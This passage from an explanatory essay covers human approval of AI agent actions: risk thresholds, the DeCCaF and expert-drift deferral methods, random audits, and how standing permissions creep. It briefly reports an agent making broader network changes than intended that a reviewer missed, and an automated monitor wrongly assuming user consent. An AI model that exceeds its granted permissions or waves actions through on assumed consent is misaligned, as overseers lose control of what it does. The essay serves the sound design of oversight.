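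A threshold saves time only if the scores separate safe actions from dangerous ones. The scores separated Turan's 125 mostly difficult actions poorly, and the best policy was to send almost all of them to the reviewer. The threshold also reflects somebody's tolerance for risk. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in different roles, it called 87 safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as a "cautious" one.

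A system should require approval when the estimated risk is high and, under a separate threshold, when there is little data behind the estimate. For example, an estimated 1 per cent risk of fraud is more reliable if it is based on thousands of similar invoices than if the model has no data on invoices from the supplier's country.

Thresholds leave open which reviewer should get a request, and whether that reviewer has time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF that settles both together. It works in three steps:

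1. A classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and so how likely its own answer is to be right.
2. A second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about that case. It learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's answer per case.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It maximises the total estimated chance of correct decisions, while giving every case to one decision-maker and keeping to each reviewer's workload limit.

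During training, the method gives more weight to the more expensive mistakes.

Assigning the whole batch together can produce more correct answers than assigning each request in turn. Suppose two reviewers can take one request each. Ana would be right about the first request 95 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, while Ben's figures are 90 and 60. Giving the first request to Ana, the better reviewer for it, leaves Ben with the second and yields an expected 1.55 correct answers, whereas swapping them yields 1.8.

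Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated fraud analysts. They created six scenarios by varying the number of applications flagged for review and the relative cost of errors. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4 per cent on average. It was significantly better than an earlier method in five scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth. In one central scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant, wrong decisions cost 15 per cent less with DeCCaF than with random assignment.

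These results show the value of sending cases to the right person, but not how few cases a company could send to people. The tests split the work about equally among the nine simulated analysts and the classifier, so the analysts still decided about nine-tenths of the flagged cases. The simulation also did not account for fatigue.

Later work drops that last assumption. FALCON, the system by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, counts how many cases a person has already handled. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't have to assume a particular pattern of fatigue. It cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy patients in the early morning but 72 per cent in the late morning. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, the method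 was more accurate than one that ignores time. The reviewers were again simulated, though in the image test their accuracy followed the accuracy curves of real annotators.

With this approach, the system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a reviewer who did badly in the morning, it may not detect that they have recovered after lunch. Feedback on approvals may also take weeks, for instance until a supplier complains.

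Assigning occasional cases at random would help with this. Alves and colleagues suggest it for a related reason. If the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, their record will look worse than it should, and random assignment allows a fair comparison. A company should also send reviewers a random sample of the requests that the second model cleared, because otherwise nobody would know how many of its approvals were wrong.

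### Small delegations that add up

The argument for fewer approvals is that reviewers have limited attention, and prompts that people click through or switch off protect very little. The main objection is that a company can give automated systems more authority than anyone intended, through what a TechRadar article calls "small, reasonable delegations that gradually build into something nobody explicitly signed off on".

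Suppose in January the booking company lets an agent cancel bookings that are unpaid after 48 hours. In March it lets the agent delete customer records that have no bookings. In June it lets a second model approve those deletions. Each decision is sensible, but together they mean that a customer who pays late can lose their whole record without human review, an outcome nobody approved.

Permissions do seem to grow gradually. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic describes experienced users' increasing use of full automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". The share of Claude Code users with their own rules for permitted commands was also rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that one approval does not establish a pattern, but an automated reviewer can also assume consent too readily. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the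 model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already consented.

Requiring approval for every action wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a reviewer who sees the cancellation on Monday and the deletion on Thursday may approve both without connecting them. But the system would have to stop when the reviewer stopped approving its actions, whereas it can keep using a standing permission that everyone has forgotten.

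The company can detect the problem if it keeps these records:

- for every standing permission, who granted it, why, what exactly it covers, when it expires and when an agent last used it
- for every action, which permission it relied on, and whether a person, a rule or a model cleared it or a veto window ran out
- for every request to a person, who answered, when the notice went out and when the answer came
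- what actually changed, according to the database or network and not the agent's summary

TechRadar's second example shows why the last record matters. A homemade agent repairs a network at 4 am but also makes three other changes that are broader than intended. The morning reviewer sees only part of this in the logs and assumes all is well. Comparing the network's settings before and after would have revealed the extra changes.

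From the record of who or what cleared each action, the booking company could see that people approved every deletion in January and almost none in July. Somebody could use the list of permissions to check what they allow together. If each permission expires after, say, three months, a manager has to review the whole list regularly and decide whether the same agent should keep all of it.
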